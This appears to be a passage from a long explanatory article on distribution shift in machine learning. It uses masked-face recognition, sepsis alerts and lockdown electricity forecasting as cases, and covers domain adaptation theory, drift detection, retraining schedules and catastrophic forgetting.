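Training with drawn masks reduces errors on real ones, but many errors remain. The competition's test set contains real masks of various types and colours, worn in different ways and photographed from different angles. On this set, *WebFace260M* compares networks trained on the same 42 million photographs with and without additional copies with masks drawn on. The masked copies reduced the false non-match rate from 47.3% to 33.9%. With a tenth of the photographs, they reduced it from 71.0% to 59.9%.

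These rates are much higher than the few per cent that NIST measured for the best commercial algorithms, but the pictures are probably much harder, since many are casual photographs from the internet rather than pictures taken at a border. Poor reference photos don't explain all the errors, though. When the bare-faced picture was of the kind used on a visa or driving licence and the other showed a mask, SenseTime's winning system still rejected about 17.5% of genuine pairs, by the same calculation as before. It rejected 0.17% when both pictures were of that kind and neither showed a mask.

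Whether mask training helps with other coverings is less clear. A scarf over the nose and mouth hides roughly the same features as a mask, so some benefit seems likely, but sunglasses hide the eyes, which a mask-trained network learns to rely on.

The invented networks from earlier show how this could go wrong. The first gave Anna's bare face the embedding (2, 0, 3, 0, 0), with more weight on the nose and mouth, and the second gave it (3, 0, 2, 0, 0), with more weight on the eyes. Suppose sunglasses set the eye numbers to zero and raise the last number as much as a mask would. The first network then produces (0, 0, 3, 0, 3), which has a similarity of 0.59 with her bare face, and the second produces (0, 0, 2, 0, 2), which has a similarity of 0.39. At the threshold of 0.50, the network that could recognise Anna in a mask rejects her in sunglasses, while the one that failed with the mask accepts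 her.

Real networks needn't behave this way. Training for most of them still includes whole faces, and MaskInv's small losses in accuracy on bare faces suggest that its student still used the nose and mouth to some extent. A mask worn with dark glasses is a more basic problem, because only the forehead and the outline of the face remain visible. Huber and colleagues suggest that their method might help with covered faces in general, but leave this for future research.

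### Photographs held up to the camera

Somebody might try to fool a face recognition system by holding up a printed photograph or a screen that shows another person's face, which is called a presentation attack. Many systems therefore run separate software to check that a living person is in front of the camera, and that software was also trained mostly on bare faces.

Fang, Damer and colleagues (2021), in *Real Masks and Spoof Faces*, tested seven of these detectors on two new kinds of attack: a picture of somebody wearing a mask, and a picture of a face with a real mask placed on it. The second kind is difficult for a detector because the mask is a real object and covers some of the printed surface that might reveal the attack. They concluded that masked attacks pose a serious threat to the security and operation of face recognition systems.

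Retraining the recognition network doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. A network that has become better at recognising Anna in a mask may also become better at matching a photograph of her in one. The operator has to update and test the attack detector separately.

### Did the gaps between groups close?

In the 2020 rally, some systems met the target for white volunteers in masks, but none did for Black volunteers. Finding out whether retraining closed this gap would require comparing each group's errors on masked faces before and after retraining. The large tests of 2021 could have provided these figures but didn't. The competition's organisers labelled the people in their test set by race and gender but didn't break down the results for masked faces by group.

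*WebFace260M* compares error rates on bare faces across racial groups and genders by dividing the highest group's rate by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal error rates. For a network trained on a random tenth of the photographs, the ratio was 1.45 for race and 1.92 for gender. Choosing training photographs to balance the groups reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

SenseTime's mask-trained system also had unequal results in the challenge's other track. On unmasked faces, it accepted 99.1% of genuine pairs in the test of white people and 92.3% in the test of East Asian people. Some of that difference may come from harder photographs in one of the tests. For masked faces, Zhang and colleagues report a single figure, 94.7%, for everyone.

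A better recognition network would have closed only part of the gap, because in some of the failures at the rally the camera never took a usable picture.

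## Which kinds of shift can new data repair?

New data can repair a shift if they include the kinds of input a model now receives, with correct labels. Developers met both conditions for masks by drawing them on photographs that were already labeled. Other changes in 2020 were harder to imitate. Hospitals, for example, could not produce realistic records of a new disease by editing old patient records.

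### Changing the weight of old examples

Sometimes the training data contain every kind of input that occurs in deployment, only in the wrong proportions. A developer may then need no new labels. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common the input x is in the training data and q(x) is how common it is in deployment.

Suppose 10% of the photographs in a training set show masked faces, while 60% of the people at a gate wear masks. Each masked photograph gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and each unmasked one gets 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the 100 masked ones then count as 600 and the 900 unmasked ones as 400, the same proportions as at the gate. The table shows how this weighting could change a developer's choice between two invented networks.

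| Network | Error on bare faces | Error on masked faces | Average without weights | Average with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| B | 3% | 8% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Without weights, A looks better. With them, the developer correctly picks B. The correction works because the p(x) cancels out:

Σ p(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · loss(x)

Here loss(x) is the average loss on input x. Importance weighting works only if this average is the same in training and deployment, so it suits covariate shift, in which the right answer for a given input doesn't change.

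If the training set contains no masked faces, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. One masked face among 1,000 photographs is hardly better, because its weight would be 600 and 60% of the training signal would come from one person on one day. By a common rule of thumb, a weighted set is equivalent to (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted examples. The 1,000 photographs are then equivalent to about 265 when 100 of them show masks, and to about three when only one does.

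Masks in early 2020 were close to this second case, since masked faces were very rare in the training data. Drawing masks on old photographs raised p(x) for masked faces from almost nothing to whatever share the developer chose. Developers had to know what the change looked like, which they could see on any street. The change also had to leave the labels intact, as a mask does.

### A limit on the error after a shift

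Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a trained model can do after a shift. In this section's letters, with P for training and Q for deployment, it is:

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The model h gives yes-or-no answers, as a verification system does. (The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from a limited sample.)

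The distance d(P, Q) is based on how often two models from the family under consideration give different answers. Each pair of models has one disagreement rate on the training inputs and another on the deployment inputs, and the distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs. It requires no labels, and one can estimate it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the distance.

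The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single model in the family can achieve on both distributions:

λ = min over h of [ error_P(h) + error_Q(h) ]

If λ is large, no model does well in both settings, and a low error on the training data reveals little about deployment.

NIST's results give a rough value for each term for masks, if we count only same-person pairs and algorithms set to NIST's limit on false matches. The training error was small for most good products, at 0.4% for Deepglint's algorithm and 1.1% for Idemia's older one. The distance was very large. With medium masks, Deepglint's algorithm rejected 2.4% of genuine travellers and Idemia's rejected 64.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 62.3% of masked pairs. On bare faces, they disagreed on at most 1.5%. The gap is at least 60.8 percentage points, so ½ d(P, Q) is at least that large for any family that includes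 both algorithms.

By contrast, λ, the lowest combined error a single network can reach on bare and masked faces, was small. Deepglint's error rates on the two add up to 2.8%, so λ can't exceed that. Since one network could handle both, retraining had a realistic goal.

For Deepglint's algorithm, the formula allows an error above 61%, about 25 times its actual error. The limit has to be this loose because it covers every model in the family, including Idemia's, which failed on 64.7% of masked pairs. The formula is more useful for showing what a repair has to change. Mask augmentation moves the training distribution closer to the deployment distribution. The remaining distance comes from differences between drawn and real masks and from the proportion of masked faces.

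Sometimes a developer also has a few labelled examples from deployment, such as photographs of people in real masks. *A theory of learning from different domains* analyses training on a weighted mixture of the two errors:

α · error_Q(h) + (1 − α) · error_P(h)

This mixture differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α) · (½ d(P, Q) + λ). A higher α therefore reduces the harm from the shift, but makes the model depend more on the small sample of new data. The best α depends on the distance d(P, Q) and on how many examples of each kind are available. In an experiment on classifying opinions in text, an intermediate α worked better than using only old data, only new data or equal weights for all examples.

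### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

An operator can use unlabelled photographs to estimate the distance, but needs labelled ones from deployment to estimate λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no algorithm can do without such labels in general, even under covariate shift.

In their setting, the learner has labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from deployment. They consider three assumptions: the shift is a covariate shift, the distance is small, and λ is small. Earlier work had shown that a small distance and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. Covariate shift can't replace either one. If it holds with only one of the other two, every algorithm has a case in which, at least half the time, it produces a model that is wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

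One of their examples works with whole numbers. The training data contain only the odd numbers from 0 to 11, all labelled "no". Deployment brings only the even ones, and the right answer for them is always "yes". No number occurs in both sets, so the right answer for a given input never changes and this counts as covariate shift. The distance between the two sets is also small for models that can only split the numbers at a threshold, because odd and even numbers alternate. But a model that gets every training example right by always answering "no" is wrong on every number in deployment.

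The proof extends this idea to two possible rules that agree on all the training data and give opposite answers on every deployment input. The learner receives the same data whichever rule is true, so it has to produce the same model. The model's error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also shows that importance weighting can backfire. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" above 0.9. The model can only answer "yes" below a single threshold and "no" above it. The best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies the tenth of inputs above 0.9.

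Now suppose all deployment inputs lie above 0.9. The model is wrong every time. Weighting moves the threshold to 1, and the model becomes right every time. But if the right answer above 0.9 has meanwhile changed to "no", the original model is always right and the reweighted one always wrong. The labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs are identical in both situations, so they can't show the developer whether to apply the weights. (The second situation is a concept shift.)

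These worst cases show that adaptation needs knowledge from outside the data to succeed, not that it usually fails. For masks, people supplied that knowledge by keeping Anna's name on her photograph after drawing a mask on it.

Unlabelled data can still help when the assumptions are strong enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which most of the examples a learner needs can be unlabelled examples from deployment. But they found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases.

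Another approach is to train a network so that its internal representations of old and new inputs look alike, which shrinks the distance directly. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* proves that this forces some errors when the frequency of each correct answer also changes. Suppose half of the training pairs show the same person but only 10% of the deployment pairs do. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both settings, the system will answer "same person" equally often in both. Its two error rates must then add up to at least 40%.

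### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals had a harder problem than airports in the spring of 2020. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

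Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alerts had increased. They collected the program's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned each hospital's records by the date of its first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day.

Three weeks before the first case, the program issued alerts for 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, the figure was 21% (1,363 of 6,634). Part of this increase came from a 35% fall in the number of patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so those who remained were sicker on average. With the same 953 alerts, the smaller number of patients would have raised the share to about 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, and two weeks later it reached 1,504 a day.

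This looks like concept shift, because familiar symptoms had a new cause. Suppose that before the pandemic, 40 of every 100 patients with fever, fast pulse and low oxygen had bacterial sepsis. Then 100 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same symptoms but no bacterial infection. Now 40 of 200 patients with these symptoms have bacterial sepsis, so the probability has fallen from 40% to 20%. Weighting the old records differently won't correct this, because the old records with these symptoms all support the 40% figure.

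However, Wong and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the alerts were, so they can't show that the right answers changed. The program might have correctly identified more very ill people. Even then, they point out that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, which may not have suited COVID-19.

Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on what the model receives as input. If the program had also received COVID-19 test results, the two groups of patients in the example would no longer have looked the same, and the right answer for a given combination of symptoms and test result might have stayed the same over time. But the old records contained no positive tests, so the developers would have lacked examples, as they did with masks, and this time they could not have drawn them.

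### Electricity demand in lockdown

The French lockdown of March 2020 changed electricity demand just as suddenly. Demand on a cold Tuesday morning now looked more like demand on a Saturday, because offices and shops were closed. Power companies need accurate forecasts to plan production because they can store little electricity.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude of EDF, the main French electricity company, tested several ways to repair the forecasts. Their basic model adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained a separate version for each half hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

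The lockdown changed the correct demand forecast for the same day and temperature, which is concept shift, and the calendar and weather data did not reflect the change. But the company learned the actual demand soon after each forecast, so the model could be updated continually to correct its errors.

One of the methods is the Kalman filter. It keeps the shape of each effect fixed and multiplies it by a factor θ, which it corrects after every forecast. With a single effect f, the correction is:

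new θ = old θ + [ P·f / (P·f² + σ²) ] × (actual demand − forecast)

Here P is the variance that measures the model's uncertainty about θ, not the distribution P above, and σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise in demand. Suppose the forecast is 50 gigawatts, θ is 1, the actual demand is 42 gigawatts, and σ² is 4. If P is 0.0004, the filter treats most of the 8-gigawatt error as noise, and its next forecast under the same conditions would be 48.4 gigawatts. If P is 0.04, that forecast would be 42.3 gigawatts.

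A high P would make the forecasts jumpy in normal times, so the researchers raised the uncertainty once, at the start of the lockdown. They call this a break. The table shows the average percentage error of several methods.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, no adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
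| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mixture of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter with a break had 43% less error in the first month than the basic model. Fine-tuning did almost as well. It started from the old coefficients and adjusted them on the few days of lockdown data available. What changed most was how strongly each weekday's forecast depended on the previous day's demand. Monday's coefficient, for example, fell because demand no longer jumped after the weekend.

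Neither method helps much on the first day, when there are no lockdown data to learn from. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so its data could substitute for the missing examples, as drawn masks did in face recognition. Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on Italian data and applied the same changes, scaled to French demand, to the French model. On the first two days, this gave a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the filter with a break and 3,005 for the basic model. It then became worse than no adaptation, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

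The best result in the first month came from a mixture that weighted each forecast by its recent accuracy. One of these forecasts treated every day as a Saturday. It was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09%, but it was too low when the others were too high. Including it reduced the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, though that was still twice the error before the lockdown.

The figures are probably a little better than a power company could have achieved at the time, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts and designed the methods when the lockdown was already under way. The comparison between the methods is still fair, since they all had the same temperature data.

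### Why the repairs differed

The table compares the three cases by the conditions that affected a repair.

| | Was the shift visible? | When did right answers arrive? | Did the old conditions return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Yes, in each photograph | Seldom at the gate, but old labels still applied | Largely, within a few years |
| Sepsis alerts | Only as a rise in alerts | Slowly, after checking patients' records | Not by the end of the study in April 2020 |
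| Electricity | Yes, within a day | Within about a day | Partly, by June 2020 |

The electricity model recovered within weeks even though the right answers had changed, which in theory is harder to repair than covariate shift. Getting labels quickly seems to have mattered more than the type of shift. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* explains that in hospitals, finding out whether a diagnosis was right can mean following a patient for years and ordering tests that normal care doesn't require. Nobody in Michigan could quickly collect the data for a better model, so switching off the alerts was a reasonable response.

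The best repair also depends on how old conditions return. An electricity model can lose accuracy on lockdown conditions once the lockdown is over, because a country is either locked down or not, and tomorrow will probably resemble today. At an airport, masked and bare-faced travellers stand in the same queue, so a face recognition network must stay accurate on both.

### Noticing a shift

Masks and lockdowns were obvious without software. For slower or less obvious changes, usually called drift, operators can run a detector alongside the model. Some detectors track the model's errors, so they need labels soon after each prediction. Others only compare recent inputs with older ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that this second kind can't detect concept shift if the overall pattern of inputs stays the same. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing how they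 commit fraud while keeping the overall pattern of transactions constant.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) compared detectors on seven datasets. Those that work without labels did reasonably or very well when the inputs changed, but poorly when the labels changed. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that track errors, using artificial sequences of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. The researchers tried to set each detector to raise no false alarms on unchanging data, but two raised them at every setting tried. The others still raised an alarm under pure covariate shift. The researchers count this as a mistake, because such an alarm implies that the operator should retrain the model even though the underlying rule is the same.

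The mask case suggests that retraining can be the right response to covariate shift too, if the model never learned to handle the new inputs. An operator therefore needs to know what kind of shift has occurred and whether the model already handles the new inputs.

False alarms also accumulate when a detector runs repeatedly. If it runs once a day with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. An operator who monitors many inputs separately will get several every week. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers who receive too many begin to ignore the alerts or turn them off, much as the hospital in Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Choosing a good detector is also difficult because published scores depend on which model the detector monitors and how the testers count repeated alarms, according to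 *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026).

A hospital study shows that a shift detector that uses no labels can still be useful. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to predict who would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones. It found no significant shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Updating the model whenever the detector raised an alarm significantly improved predictions during the pandemic. These updates required labels, which were available after two weeks for this model.

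### When retraining pays

Retraining costs money, and so do the errors of an outdated model. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the two. In the simplest version, c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of one unit of loss and N the number of predictions in each period. The decision then depends on a single ratio:

α = c / (e · N)

(This α is unrelated to the mixture weight above.) For example, if retraining costs £10,000, each error costs £5 and the system makes 10,000 predictions a month, α is 0.2. Retraining then has to lower the error rate by 20 percentage points to pay for itself in one month, or by two points to do so in ten months. It is difficult for the operator to predict how much accuracy the old model will lose and how long the new one will stay accurate.

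*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining schedules using records from an emergency department in Western Australia. The model predicts, when a patient arrives, whether the hospital will admit them. The researchers trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one copy unchanged and retrained others every three or six months on all the data available by then.

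The fixed model's daily estimate of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4. With retraining every six months, the error was 4.0, and with retraining every three months, it was 4.5. The difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant, so the hospital could have retrained every six months and done half the work. Similarly, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that monthly retraining was no worse than weekly retraining and took 75% less computation.

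AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, would have missed most of the fixed model's problem. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home, so it can stay high even when all the model's probabilities are too high or too low. The fixed model's AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training, although its bed forecasts had become much worse. A face recognition system has a similar problem when its scores shift but its threshold stays the same.

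Regular retraining didn't fully protect the hospital from sudden changes either. Williams and colleagues found the worst results in early 2022, during Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave. They note that the retrained models learned from all earlier data, so data reflecting a large recent change could still be only a small part of the training set. The developers of the French electricity model avoided this problem by giving the filter the date of the break.

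### What adapting without new data requires

All of these repairs depend on new examples, real or drawn. A person can sometimes adapt without them. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has just received a certain drug can work out which symptoms the drug might hide before making any mistakes there. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that copes with a large enough set of shifts without retraining must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

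The theorem covers shifts that come from interventions, meaning outside changes to a variable. A local intervention sets a variable to a new value, or transforms its current value, without regard to the other variables. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The system makes decisions that don't affect the conditions on which its score depends. Predicting a disease qualifies, but treating it doesn't.
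- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so at least some shifts require a different decision.
- The system does well under all local interventions on all the relevant variables, and under all random mixtures of them. The relevant variables include every common cause, even if the system can't observe it.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely tuned ones in which a variable influences the outcome but never changes the expected score. Mathematically, the result holds for "almost all" environments.

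The proof also assumes that the system receives a description of each shift. A system that has to discover the shift itself has a harder task, so it needs at least the same knowledge.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the system changes its decisions. Suppose a system predicts whether a patient has a disease and scores a point for each correct answer. It can't examine the patient, so the best prediction is "yes" only if more than half of patients have the disease. Now an experimenter gives the disease to a random fraction r of patients and leaves the others alone. If the natural rate is b, the total rate is r + (1 − r)·b. As r increases, a perfect system switches from "no" to "yes" when the total rate reaches 50%. If it switches at r = 0.375, b must be 20%.

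The experimenter can then vaccinate everybody and repeat the test. If the system now switches at r = 0.444, the natural rate has fallen to 10%, so the vaccine prevents the disease. The experimenter has learned this causal relation from the system's predictions alone. Richens and Everitt show that enough such tests reveal every causal relation among the variables that influence the score.

Because real systems make mistakes, the researchers also prove a version of the result for imperfect systems. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the system's expected score and the best possible one. When regret is small, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal relations may be impossible to detect. The researchers also measured how the recovered model's accuracy depended on regret in simulations with 1,000 random environments. Finally, they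 prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The theorem shows that somebody could reconstruct the causal model from the system's decisions under all the shifts. The system doesn't have to contain an explicit diagram of causes. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that handles only masks, because a single shift reveals few causal relations. It also doesn't apply to the electricity model, which adapted by learning from new data.

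The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train such a system. Richens and Everitt note that a system can't learn a causal model if its training data fit several equally well, and more of the same data doesn't remove the ambiguity. A million more hospital records from 2019 would have shown which symptoms occur with sepsis, but not how a new virus would produce the same symptoms.

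## What happens when a model is updated again and again?

The developers who retrained face recognition for masks in 2020 still had their old photographs, so they could train on masked and bare faces together. A network trained on one kind of photograph and then the other usually gets worse at the first kind as it learns the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Several methods reduce it, but each has drawbacks, and training on all the data at once still worked best in the face recognition experiments described below.

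### How new training overwrites old skills

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) traces the term "catastrophic forgetting" to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who described the problem in 1989. They chose the word "catastrophic" because neural networks forgot far more than people do.

The cause lies in the way networks learn. At each step, the training process computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the current photographs. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

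new θ = old θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η sets the size of the step. If every photograph in the batch shows a masked face, the formula doesn't account for the damage a step does to recognition of bare faces.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b, and makes these errors:

error on bare faces = (a − 1)²

error on masked faces = (a + b − 3)²

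An airport trains the model on bare faces in 2019, on masked faces alone in 2020, and on bare faces alone when the masks come off. In the second round, raising a lowers the error on masked faces exactly as much as raising b by the same amount, so training raises both equally.

| Training round | a | b | Error on bare faces | Error on masked faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
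| Then masked faces | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Then bare faces again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third round restores the network's performance on bare faces but undoes part of what it learned about masks, even though a = 1 and b = 2 would have worked for both. If the airport kept alternating, this network would gradually approach that solution, with its errors falling to a quarter of their previous size in each cycle. Real networks have millions of parameters and no guarantee of approaching a shared solution this way, and the travellers in each round would still be checked by a network trained for the previous round.

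### Face recognition in ten steps

In *CLFace*, Hasan, Sami and Nasrabadi (2024) measured forgetting in real face recognition networks. They trained a 50-layer network on half of the people in MS1MV2, a dataset of 5.8 million photographs. They then divided the remaining people into ten groups and trained the network on each group in turn, without reusing earlier photographs. None of the people in the test photographs were in the training data.

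The table gives results from three of their tests. AgeDB compares photographs taken at different ages, and CFP-FP compares frontal with profile views. For both, the table shows the share of correct decisions. For IJB-C, which mixes good and bad photographs, it shows the share of genuine pairs accepted at a fixed limit on false matches.

| Training | AgeDB | CFP-FP | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the people only | 97.01% | 94.62% | 92.94% |
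| Ordinary fine-tuning in ten steps | 94.77% | 94.13% | 90.05% |
| CLFace in ten steps | 97.02% | 94.71% | 93.05% |
| Everyone at once | 98.08% | 97.80% | 96.46% |

The network performed worse after ordinary fine-tuning on ten groups of new, correctly labelled people. Its share of wrong decisions on AgeDB rose from 3.0% to 5.2%. With the same people in five larger groups, it rose only to 4.4%.

CLFace avoids this with a teacher and a student, as MaskInv does, but here the teacher is the network from the previous step and the student starts as a copy of it. The loss penalises changes in the student's intermediate layers and in the direction of its embeddings. For one photograph, the penalty on direction is:

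1 − cos(old embedding, new embedding)

This stops the embeddings from rotating as a whole, so it might also reduce the need to recompute a gallery, although Hasan and colleagues didn't test that possibility.

However, CLFace avoids forgetting partly by learning very little. It gained 0.11 percentage points on IJB-C, while training on everyone at once gained 3.52. One reason is that CLFace doesn't use the new people's identity labels. In an experiment with five steps, the researchers added a loss that uses these labels. The result on CFP-FP rose to 96.35%, achieving more than half of the possible gain, but the result on AgeDB fell to 96.85%, slightly below where it had started.

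The new groups in these experiments contained new people, not people in masks. Going from bare faces to masked ones and back would change the images more, so forgetting could well be worse.

### Keeping some of the old photographs

The simplest remedy is replay. The developer stores some of the old photographs, mixes a few into every batch of new ones, and trains on the combined loss. In the two-parameter example, replay leads directly to a = 1 and b = 2. Drawing masks on a tenth of the training photographs, as developers did in 2021, amounts to replay with all the old data.

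Replay works less well when the developer can store only a few pictures. *Continual Learning of Personalized Generative Face Models with Experience Replay* (Wang, Qi and Sengupta, 2024) studied models that generate pictures of one person and are updated as new photographs of that person arrive. A random selection of old photographs prevented most forgetting when the store was fairly large, but with a small store the models still lost earlier versions of the person's appearance. Choosing the stored photographs with a convex hull, the tightest outer boundary around a set of points, gave better results.

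Hasan and colleagues consider storing examples impractical for systems with millions of people. Computation is a bigger obstacle than disk space, because retraining on old examples takes longer as the collection grows. At the paper's resolution of 112 by 112 pixels, an uncompressed colour photograph takes about 38 kilobytes, so the 42 million photographs SenseTime trained on would take 1.6 terabytes and fit on one hard drive.

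Privacy is a more serious problem. *Rehearsal-Free Domain Continual Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023), a paper on detecting photographs held up to the camera, objects to replay because face images are sensitive to store and transfer. The law may also prevent replay. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, biometric data used to identify people belong to a special category, which organisations may process only on specific grounds such as explicit consent. Organisations must also have a purpose for keeping personal data and delete the data when they are no longer needed for it. A company that photographs visitors to let them through a door can't assume it may keep the pictures to train next year's network.

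### Protecting the parameters that matter

A developer who has to delete the old photographs can instead record which parameters were important for them. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training on the old data, and Fᵢ measures its importance. The weight λ determines how strongly the method protects old skills. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each parameter back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for the more important parameters.

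The developer first trains the network on bare faces and saves all its parameters. She then calculates their importance from the same photographs:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

This is the Fisher information. It is large if a small change in parameter i would strongly affect the probability p that the network gives to an answer y for a photograph x. Once she has computed it, she can delete the photographs and train on masked faces with the penalty.

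In the two-parameter example, a has positive importance and b has none, because b doesn't affect bare faces. The penalty therefore holds a at 1, and training raises b to 2. Both errors are then zero, even though the developer no longer has any bare faces to train on.

Real networks are harder to protect. The method stores two extra numbers per parameter, the old value and the importance, and treats each parameter separately. A full record would also need a number for every pair of parameters, or about 50 trillion numbers for a network with 10 million parameters. Without those pairwise numbers, the method can't account for cases where changing one parameter might be harmless if another changed at the same time. Each round of training also marks more parameters as important, which leaves fewer free to change in the next.

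### Adding new parameters

Training on masked faces can't erase what a network learned from bare ones if the old parameters don't change. A developer could keep the whole network for bare faces fixed, train a second set of parameters for masked faces, and use a mask detector to choose between them. Ngan and colleagues sketched a similar design for NIST, with separate features for the area around the eyes.

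The main drawback is memory use. One method from 2016 keeps the parameters from every earlier task, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) note in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. A developer can save memory by adding only a few parameters for each new task, but this limits how much the network can learn.

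In face recognition, the new parameters must also produce embeddings comparable with those from the old parameters, because passport photos show bare faces. The system has to select which set of parameters to use. This is easy enough with masks, which a camera can detect, but much harder when a lens gets slightly worse every month.

### Losing the ability to learn

Repeated training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A network that has forgotten bare faces can relearn them from more photographs of bare faces, but if it has lost plasticity, it learns poorly even from good new data.

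*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this with a long sequence of simple tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 others. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs, and later tasks are no harder than earlier ones.

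On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, a much simpler model with no hidden layers. The result depended on the size of the training steps, but accuracy fell substantially at every size tested.

A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation. An 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of pictures, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the pictures from earlier classes always kept in the training set. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 classes, it began to do worse, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Both networks had the same data, so the older one's long training must have caused the difference.

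Dohare and colleagues found that many units inside these networks had become inactive or had come to do the same thing as others, which left less variety to build on. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness:

new u = 0.99 · old u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum adds up the sizes of the weights that connect it to the next layer. A unit with a low u contributes little, so it can be replaced. The method gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't immediately disturb what the network already does. Because the new unit starts with a low u, the method doesn't let it be replaced again for a while.

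In the experiment with 100 classes, replacing just one of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. The method also did best on the long ImageNet sequence. Two other methods that keep the weights small helped too, but some popular training techniques, such as dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

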